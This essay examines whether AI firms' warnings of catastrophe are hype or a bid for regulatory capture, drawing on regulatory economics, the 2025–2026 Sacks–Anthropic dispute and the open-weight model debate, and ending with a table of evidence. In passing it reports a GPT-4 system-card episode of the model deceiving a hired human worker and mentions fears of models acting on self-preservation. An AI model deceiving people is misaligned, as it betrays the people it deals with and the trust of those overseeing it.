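# Do Warnings of AI Catastrophe Serve the Leading AI Firms? Two Rival Accusations and the Evidence

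## The accusations and who makes them

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were competing to build the most capable AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

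AI companies have warned that their own product might kill everyone, which is unusual for a company. Two groups of critics say that such warnings benefit the companies, but they disagree about how. Researchers in AI ethics and writers on the left make the hype accusation, which is that the warnings advertise the product by making it sound very powerful and draw attention away from the damage AI does now. Investors, advocates of open-source software and, later, officials of the second Trump administration make the capture accusation, which is that the warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated firms, or some of them, at the public's expense. Most people who make the hype accusation want more regulation of AI companies, and most who make the capture accusation want less. Defenders of the warnings say that firms and investors who would rather have no rules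 also benefit from dismissing the danger.

*Catastrophic risk*, in this dispute, is the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction, whether through misuse or through the system's own conduct. *Present harms* are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuse. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the press release that governments should confront the threat to human existence while also grappling with misinformation and malicious use, though people often argue as if one had to choose between the two kinds of concern. The statement itself proposed no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which said the aim was to "open up discussion". The case that it was a lobbying document therefore has to draw on other things the signatories did, such as Altman's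 proposal to a Senate committee two weeks earlier that the government license the most capable models.

### Criti-hype before the chatbots

The hype accusation is older than the statement, and its vocabulary comes from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In 2021 Vinsel published an essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, about critics who accept promoters' claims that a technology is about to transform the world, but present the change as a danger instead of a benefit. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces the main passage. Vinsel compares these critics to people who take startups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". He calls what they produce "criti-hype", criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He also criticized academics, writing that since at least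 the 1990s university researchers had won grants to study the social and moral side of successive emerging technologies, and that many had repeated or exaggerated the industry's most dramatic forecasts.

Two of Vinsel's examples concerned social media: Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which former employees of the platforms express regret for what they built. He thought both were far too ready to believe the platforms' claims that they could steer behaviour. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, has made the same objection. Curmudgucation (2022), an education blog, quotes his complaint that the film "supposes that tech did what it claims it did". On the podcast Machines Like Us, he argued that a company that shows advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders has merely found an audience,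 without taking control of anyone's mind.

Doctorow also explained how such criticism can make money for the companies it targets. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, from April 2022, argues that Google and Facebook can charge a premium for advertising because they tell advertisers that machine learning can bypass customers' judgement. Doctorow finds the evidence for this thin. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. When Facebook experimented on 61 million users to see whether it could get them to vote, it persuaded about 280,000, less than half of one percent. Barack Obama then blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people in a speech at Stanford. In Doctorow's view, this amounted to a former president vouching for the product, which Google could quote in its sales literature.

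The argument can hold even if nobody is lying, and Doctorow allows that the companies may sincerely believe in their mind control. But the claim about the product must be false, because if the platforms really could control minds, Obama's speech was a sound warning that happened to be good for business. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore presupposes that the danger is inflated, which still has to be shown with separate evidence.

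### The ethicists' version

The argument had reached AI by March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, had published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models. Four of the paper's authors criticised the letter: Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to expose synthetic media. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds, according to their statement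 as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. It says regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter put forward a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Her criticism does not amount to a charge against OpenAI or Google, which the letter asked to stop. The charge that a warning helps sell the laboratories' products fits the extinction statement better, because people selling those products signed it.

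The four authors wrote of hype, not criti-hype. They also claimed that talk of future catastrophe takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Vinsel's word does not cover this distraction claim. Gebru has since repeated it, for instance in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. In 2025, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, published *The AI Con*, a book against the hype. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the suspicion to the field's name, calling it a marketing term that John McCarthy and colleagues chose in 1955 to group varied problems together, please a funder and keep their distance from the rival field of cybernetics.

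Most of those who applied Vinsel's label, "criti-hype", to talk of AI doom were journalists. The hosts of a Vice podcast did so when they introduced Vinsel and his essay, remarking that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". The label reappeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Richard Seymour called this criti-hype in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

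Seymour stretches Vinsel's term, which was meant for outsiders who borrow a promoter's claims. Coxon and Hubinger were insiders who issued the claim and the criticism together. Seymour grants that both men mean what they say. His main argument is that researchers speak of a language model's "goals" as shorthand for regularities in its output, then reason as if those goals were causes that could give rise to further goals, such as self-preservation. He is at least trying to supply the missing premise, that the danger is inflated, but his argument is not decisive, because a reader can agree that a model has no inner life and still worry about what its regular outputs will do once it is operating other machines.

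Others make the argument in terms of advertising. Coxon insists that the warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for trillion-dollar stock-market listings, and investors at that price want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also sees investors as an audience for the warnings, along with the press, and thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

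An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026) gives a more specific example to check, a story about GPT-4 deceiving a hired human worker. OpenAI published the story in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's training and failures, but left out the prompts and interventions its human testers had used to help the episode along. No law required the company to publish the card, and the essayist guesses that a frightening account of the product was "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made the model look more capable than it was, which is evidence of inflation, though the motive remains a guess.

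### The capture accusation

On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen told an interviewer a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Andreessen (2023) rejects the danger outright, arguing that AI is a technology people own and control and that killer robots belong in films.

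Andreessen uses Prohibition to explain why serious people disagree with him. As Fortune (2023) retells the analogy, devout Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was corrupting the country, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they would get rich selling illegal liquor. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he calls the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and says that the bootleggers tend to win, getting "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". The underlying idea is that a firm can profit from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens competitors more. If someone objects that Hinton and Bengio had no laboratory to enrich, Andreessen can count them as Baptists.

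Scientists made the same accusation that autumn, as governments prepared for the first international summit on AI safety. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry, and warned that if they succeeded a handful of companies would control AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

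LeCun and Ng were chiefly defending *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People who release such models have reason to be alarmed by talk of catastrophe, because a legal duty to prevent misuse could be far harder for them to meet than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, even if the law were worded the same for both. The company can watch how customers use its model, refuse some requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer who has published the parameters can do none of this.

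Some critics do not fit either camp. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of model development would concentrate power in the few organisations with access to the best models. His conclusion is close to Andreessen's, but he was worried about unaccountable power and took the possibility of serious societal harm from AI more seriously. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made the ethicists' point in March 2023, when they complained that the pause letter passed over real risks in favour of speculative ones. A few months later they opposed licensing, partly because it would concentrate the market further. Critics can also make the capture accusation while supporting strict rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate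 AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Donald Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but also refuses to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 a senior White House official took up the accusation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made", and that its builders do not fully understand their systems. David Sacks, a venture investor then serving as Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused him on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

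Others joined in, and most had a stake in the dispute. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the exchange. Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023 and ran a competing laboratory, xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

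Anthropic responded on 21 October. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) points to the company's support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He adds that Anthropic has tens of thousands of startup customers, that they are among its most important, and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". He would have preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

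This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush the small companies that build on its models, but not to the rest of the accusation. Startups that buy Claude, Anthropic's model, are its customers, and the accusers were thinking of competitors, such as companies that train their own models and give them away. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Fortune (2026) explained it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, which eliminates competition from other AI startups and from open-source models. Another critic in the same report blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI and worried that this dislike was making business difficult for AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are effective advertising.

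*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after leaving the post of czar, Sacks wanted developers held accountable through product liability rather than official approval. He argued that if the labs believed their own warnings, they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic".

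People who do believe in catastrophic risk have also accused Anthropic. Albergotti cites Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that the company's employees are sincerely worried but calls the company hypocritical. Shapira argues that when a safety-minded laboratory keeps building AI, it makes it look acceptable for anyone to do so.

### Who gains if nobody worries

Albergotti did not think that Clark and Amodei were faking. He called Sacks's claim "a convenient line" for some of Anthropic's competitors and for the accelerationists in the White House, who want AI to advance faster and with few restrictions. This is the counter-charge, that the accusers also stand to gain. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in startups that new rules might burden. LeCun's employer was giving away its Llama models in 2023, and its leaders were the ones who had not signed the extinction statement.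 Mitchell had moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Neither these interests nor Anthropic's revenue shows whether the accusers or Amodei are right about the danger.

Companies with much more money publicly defended open models in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing restrictions. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, presents open models as successors to the open-source software on which most of the internet runs. PPC Land counted 77 companies, foundations, venture firms and research groups among the signatories. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatures show that many kinds of company want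 open models left unrestricted, but not that these companies dismiss catastrophic risk, since Altman and Hassabis had both signed the 2023 statement.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, although Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models. Amodei responded on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also wrote that a ban on Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal", a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Critics could use this concession, because outsiders can observe the gain but not the intention.

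Firms do not speak for all their employees, either. Willison (2026) compares the Nvidia letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out four days later and called for an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Its signatories included 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### Six kinds of company

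The leading AI companies earn money in different ways, and a given rule would hurt some and help others. Yet people who make either accusation tend to speak of "Big AI" or "the AI incumbents" as if the companies were one party.

| Group | Examples | Main source of money | What it has reason to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to their own closed models | Delays to new models; cheap or free substitutes |
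| Diversified technology giants | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Advertising, cloud computing, software, retail | Rules that reach their older businesses |
| Open-weight developers | Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Mistral | Services around models that anyone can download | Duties to control a model after release |
| Chip sellers | Nvidia, AMD | Hardware for everyone who trains or runs models | Limits on training, or on exports |
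| Venture investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Greylock | Rising value of the startups they own | Costs that fall on those startups |
| Small application companies | Startups that build on Claude or its competitors | Products that run on other firms' models | Dearer models; liability for what the models do |

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all qualify, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little other business. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so each of these larger companies can lose a customer to the developer it has invested in and still profit from the sale.

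An incumbent is a firm with an established position to protect in a particular market. Nvidia is the incumbent in AI chips, and a rule that slowed the training of new models would reduce its sales, even though it might preserve OpenAI's lead over its followers. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would spare Anthropic some competition but leave application companies with fewer cheap models to choose from. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the most established venture firms, has invested in both OpenAI and Mistral, one of OpenAI's open-weight challengers.

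## What each accusation predicts

A warning of catastrophe can make a company richer only if somebody responds by handing over money or holding back a competitor. In the hype accusation, those people are mainly investors, customers and recruits, while in the capture accusation they are lawmakers who pass the rules the company wants. The two accusations therefore predict different behaviour from the same firms, and some of the predictions conflict.

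### How a warning could pay

An investor who hears that a model may soon design weapons or build its own successor will probably conclude that it could also do a great deal of paid work, and may pay more for a share in the company. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* gives an example. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about five kinds of danger, from AI systems that go rogue to extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the essay "a pitch deck too". The timing is weak evidence that the essay helped, since investors had presumably been discussing a deal of that size before it came out and could also look at Anthropic's sales.

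Customers and recruits may reason like the investor. A bank that hears a model can break into computer systems may buy it to test its own defences, and an ambitious researcher may want to work on whatever matters most. But the bank may instead keep the model off its network, and the researcher may decide not to help build it.

The hype accusation also faces a free-rider problem, because a warning that AI is terrifyingly powerful would advertise every company's models, including those of companies that stay silent and avoid the bad press. A firm that wanted only this general effect could leave the warnings to its competitors. To gain an advantage over them, it has to add that it is the careful one, a claim that The New Republic describes as both moral and a "competitive moat". The hype accusation is therefore more plausible when a firm's warning also compares it favorably with other laboratories.

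The hype accusation also concerns lawmakers, whose time is limited. A committee that spends its hearings on future superintelligence has fewer left for hiring software that discriminates now, and a duty that applies only to future systems requires nothing of companies until someone builds one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that the subject brought officials and companies closer together. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that most work under the heading of safety was voluntary and led by industry, and that companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set testing standards for the British and American AI safety institutes. These ties would benefit the firms even if attention to present harms never fell. Researchers can measure separately whether it did.

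### Why a firm might want rules

If the capture accusation is right, the companies welcome regulation, and economists have had a theory of why companies would do so for half a century. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people and companies can't, so companies try to get the state to use that power for them. Stigler says they ask for subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices.

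Cash subsidies would draw new firms into the industry to share them, so an industry with enough political strength will prefer to keep newcomers out. Stigler's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Industries also want to restrict substitutes, and he remarks that butter producers would like to suppress margarine.

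Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most capable models would have controlled entry to the market. OpenAI's request in March 2025 was closer to what the butter producers wanted. The company asked the American government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap open-weight models, and called DeepSeek "state-controlled" (Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). OpenAI based that request on rivalry with China, which shows that a firm can try to exclude a competitor without mentioning extinction.

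Stigler thought there were limits to what industries could get from government. Official procedures are slow and costly, outsiders gain a voice in the industry's affairs, and small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government restricted oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler's theory therefore predicts some concession to small firms, so an exemption for small AI developers does not prove that incumbents stayed out of the drafting.

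Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, think Stigler exaggerated, since industries spent the following decades fighting environmental and consumer laws and often lost. They also question his evidence. Stigler found that in the 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on lorries where railway hauls were short and lorries competed with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy lorries endanger fewer people on empty roads, so the limits could also have been meant to protect the public. Stigler also assumed that a rule that helps an industry must hurt everyone else, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out that it can help both.

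### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm profits from a rule that it must also obey. The paper compares this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that raises a competitor's costs doesn't have to take such a loss, and it gains at once, even if the competitor survives. For example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

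The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm sells whatever the fringe leaves over:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, p the price, D total demand, S the fringe's supply, and a the strength of the cost-raising strategy. When a goes up, the fringe's costs go up, the fringe produces less, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. The strategy is sure to pay if, at that unchanged quantity, the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. From the equation above, the rise in price is

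Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the fringe to produce one more unit, s is how much the fringe's supply responds to a one-dollar change in price, and d is how much buyers' demand responds. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the fringe's cost per unit, and supply responds four times as strongly as demand. The price then rises by $8, and the dominant firm profits from any such rule that adds less than $8 to its own average cost.

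This is harder to apply to AI because much of the cost of a safety law is fixed. A written safety protocol costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it raises prices only if a competitor leaves the market or never enters it. Salop and Scheffman allow for competitors leaving, and *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, explores the range of fixed costs over which raising them for rivals is profitable.

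The other difficulty is that buyers may have alternatives. If they respond very strongly to price, d is large and the gain shrinks towards nothing. American companies that can download a free Chinese model have good reason to respond strongly. An American developer would gain little from burdening its domestic competitors while that model stayed available, so the capture accusation predicts that the developer will care a great deal about how a law treats open-weight models.

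### Baptists and the small print

Stigler thought that informed voters would have rejected the oil import quotas in a direct vote. But voting directly on every question would be impractical, so voters leave such decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) adds an account of how moral arguments help an industry get the rules it wants. Yandle began reviewing federal regulations in 1976, expecting to teach the regulators economics, and found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing a costly rule. His analogy, which Andreessen later applied to Prohibition, was about laws that close bars on Sundays. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass such laws.

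Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added a point that matters more for AI, which is that bootleggers care about the details of a law and not its principle. They want a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would ruin them. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that cleans the exhaust, even if the station burned clean coal. Most environmental groups were pleased. So were eastern producers of dirty coal, because clean western coal lost its advantage. A law to reduce total pollution by whatever method was cheapest would have served the environmentalists' stated aim without removing that advantage.

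Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. As Dickinson summarises it, AI is especially susceptible to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. An official who does not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities will ask the people who built it, and they will recommend the tests they already run, which a competitor with a different design may find hard to pass. These conditions make capture easier, but they would exist whether or not the danger was real, and they do not show that capture has occurred.

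The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI firms under competitive pressure may ask the government to protect them. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI had fallen about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead had passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. The institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and compares them to the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. It also suggests that companies have a more defensive reason to join in early, which is that they expect some kind of regulation and want to avoid something worse.

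### How dismissal could pay

A company can also gain by persuading people that there is no danger. Each year without a rule saves it that year's compliance costs and lets it release models sooner, so it benefits from a delay even if it eventually loses the argument. Puller (2006), an economist who studied how firms influence environmental standards, cites analysts who claimed that limits on car emissions were delayed for several years in the 1970s. Stopping a bill is also usually easier than getting particular wording through a legislature, because a deadlock is enough.

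*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a familiar argument for delaying oversight, which is that money spent on safety assessments cannot be spent on development, and that the expense may put a startup out of business. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that even modest requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, yet the company has used a standard argument against oversight, so it makes little sense to sort companies permanently into those that warn of catastrophe and those that dismiss it.

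Many specialists worry more about this outcome than about a cartel protected by safety rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of them employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. In 15 of the interviews, they said this influence could work through agenda-setting, which means affecting which subjects officials take up. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, and list statements by Andreessen and LeCun among those that seem to serve the accuser.

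Opponents of rules also have Baptists, allies who make a sincere moral case. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later account by an economist who worked in government, finds the same alliance under deregulating administrations, though with different moral arguments. In AI these include protecting the freedom to experiment, keeping tools cheap for small businesses and not handing too much power to a few laboratories. Howard of fast.ai made the last argument with no obvious wish to help Meta profit. But a large company can use it too, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research by Widder and colleagues on how firms use "openness" to consolidate their power.

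### The net gain from a warning

One can put these effects together in a sum. Let G be what a firm gains overall by issuing a warning:

G = D + R − C − B

D is the extra demand and capital from customers, recruits and investors who think more highly of the technology after the warning. R is the firm's gain from excluded or weakened rivals. C is the firm's cost of complying with any rules that follow. B is the backlash from politicians and customers who resent the warning or believe it so strongly that they turn against the firm. Each term measures the change from what would have happened if the firm had kept quiet.

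Because of that baseline, C can be negative. The firm saves money if a warning leads to a mild law that heads off a severe one, or if lawmakers turn to distant dangers and drop a bill on discrimination that would have cost the firm more. The distraction claim therefore belongs in C. D and B begin as soon as people hear the warning, but R depends on a rule passing.

The hype accusation holds only if B is small and either D is large or C is well below zero. It does not depend on R. The capture accusation holds only if R exceeds C and B combined, and it could be true even if the warnings impressed no customers or investors. The view that the warnings are sincere is compatible with any value of G, because a frightened executive can also profit from warning. But a sincere executive should keep warning when G is clearly negative, while one who warns for profit should stop. The most useful evidence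 is therefore behaviour that is costly to the firm. Economists use the term revealed preference for what a firm's costly choices show that it wants. A speech costs very little, but a lost contract or a law that binds only the speaker may cost a lot.

Nobody has measured all four terms for any AI company, and B is especially hard to estimate in advance. The sum is useful mainly for spotting arguments that include only the gains.

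### Can both accusations be right?

The two accusations seem to contradict each other. Critics who allege hype usually think companies talk about extinction to escape binding rules, while those who allege capture think companies do it to obtain them. If a firm wants no rules, R is zero, and if it wants strict ones, C is likely to be high.

The two accusations are compatible if the firm wants rules that burden others much more than itself. For example, a company with a closed model can meet a requirement to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. The company could support this requirement and still oppose liability for discrimination, limits on the data it collects and any requirement to wait for official approval.

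Something like this may have happened in California in 2018. Legislators rushed to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act to head off a privacy ballot measure funded by a property developer. Dickinson writes that industry groups lobbied "not to kill the bill, but to shape it", and obtained exceptions and favourable definitions. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Yet Dickinson does not allege bad faith, and grants that the law expanded people's rights. The technology companies had not warned about privacy, so the example supports only the part of the argument about what happens once a bill is coming.

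Writers on the left have already begun to combine the two accusations. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* covers control of both the public narrative and the rules. It identifies 27 patterns of what it calls corporate capture and finds 249 cases of them in 100 articles, all published around the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and three international summits. Under such a broad definition, a company engages in capture whether it weakens a law or writes a strict one for its competitors.

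Combining the two accusations risks producing one that can explain anything. If Anthropic supports a bill, the accuser can say it wants to keep competitors out, and if it opposes one, that it wants to avoid regulation. The accuser therefore has to say beforehand which rules a firm should support. The combined accusation predicts that a firm will back a rule that costs its competitors much more than itself, and resist one that costs it much more than them. If a firm repeatedly supported binding duties that applied to itself and exempted the competitors it actually feared, that would count against the accusation. Support for a duty so light that everyone can meet it would not be evidence for the accusation, because the duty would exclude nobody and R would be close to zero.

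### Benefit, intention and truth

Even if a company did gain on balance from its warnings, we would still not know whether it issued them for that reason or whether the danger was real. One story in Yandle's retrospective shows well how these questions differ.

In the early 1990s, courts and officials closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with large forests of its own, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but the price of lumber soared. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Yandle quotes, the company earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

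Weyerhaeuser benefited from the restrictions, but that did not show that it had set out to, since it could have earned the same windfall by doing nothing. Judging its intentions requires other evidence, such as the fact that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. This does not prove that Weyerhaeuser brought the restrictions about, though it suggests that the company knew how to make use of them. Even an internal memo in which an executive proposed saving the owl to raise lumber prices would not have shown how many owls were left, which could be learned only by counting them.

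Critics of the AI companies often move between these questions without new evidence. The New Republic infers that Amodei cannot really believe destabilising AI systems may be one or two years away, because his proposals, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, are so modest. But the article also says that competition would prevent the companies from stopping even if they wanted to. If that is right, a sincere person in Amodei's position might also propose modest measures, because no others had a chance of being adopted.

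Whether a safety rule amounts to regulatory capture depends partly on how real the danger is, though people who make the capture accusation sometimes leave that question out. R Street says that safety legislation creates opportunities for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". Such legislation certainly can let some firms burden others, but Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest, and both parts are necessary. If unrestricted release of a certain model would probably help someone start a pandemic, a rule against releasing it may serve the public even though it makes OpenAI richer. If the model is harmless, the same rule protects OpenAI and harms everyone else.

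A speaker's financial interest is a reason to give less weight to what they say and to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain.

### What would count as evidence

The table lists what we should expect to see if each explanation is correct. "Criti-hype" here means the whole hype accusation, including the distraction claim. Self-serving dismissal explains what other speakers do, so it can be true alongside any of the other explanations. The last column marks observations that fit all four explanations and so can't help us choose between them, much as the lorry weight limits Stigler studied could be explained by either the railways' influence or concern for public safety.

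| Kind of evidence | Criti-hype | Capture | Sincere warning | Self-serving dismissal | Fits all four: decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders say, and to whom | Warnings are strongest before investors, recruits and the press, and praise the product's power | Warnings are strongest before lawmakers, with a specific rule attached | The message is the same in private, and began before there was anything to sell | Leaders play down the danger most when a bill is pending | A chief executive calls AI transformative |
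| Attention to present harms | It falls when talk of catastrophe rises | No clear prediction | It need not fall | Dismissers invoke present harms but resist rules on them too | Total coverage of AI grows |
| Positions on bills | Firms prefer voluntary promises and oppose binding duties | Firms back duties that cost rivals more, and oppose the reverse | Firms back binding duties even when rivals are exempt | Firms oppose safety duties, or want federal law to override state laws and replace them with little | A firm praises "sensible" regulation or asks for amendments |
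| Political money | Firms that warn spend little on passing safety laws | Money follows the rules that favour the donor | Money supports strict rules even at a cost to the donor | Money goes against candidates who support safety rules | Spending on lobbying rises |
| Design and cost of laws | Duties are vague or concern distant systems | Duties are cheap for their sponsor and hard for actual competitors to meet | The heaviest duties fall on the most dangerous models, including the sponsor's | Opponents forecast costs far above those that firms later incur | A fixed duty takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue |
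| Investors | Valuations rise in response to warnings | Large developers gain and their competitors lose when a rule advances | No clear prediction | Firms that opposed a rule gain when it fails | A company raises money some time after a warning |
| Customers and governments | Buyers cite the danger as proof of ability | Governments adopt the firm's rules and competitors withdraw | The firm loses business or official favour and keeps warning | Governments delay rules and repeat the dismissers' arguments | Sales rise as models improve |

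## What company leaders say, and to whom

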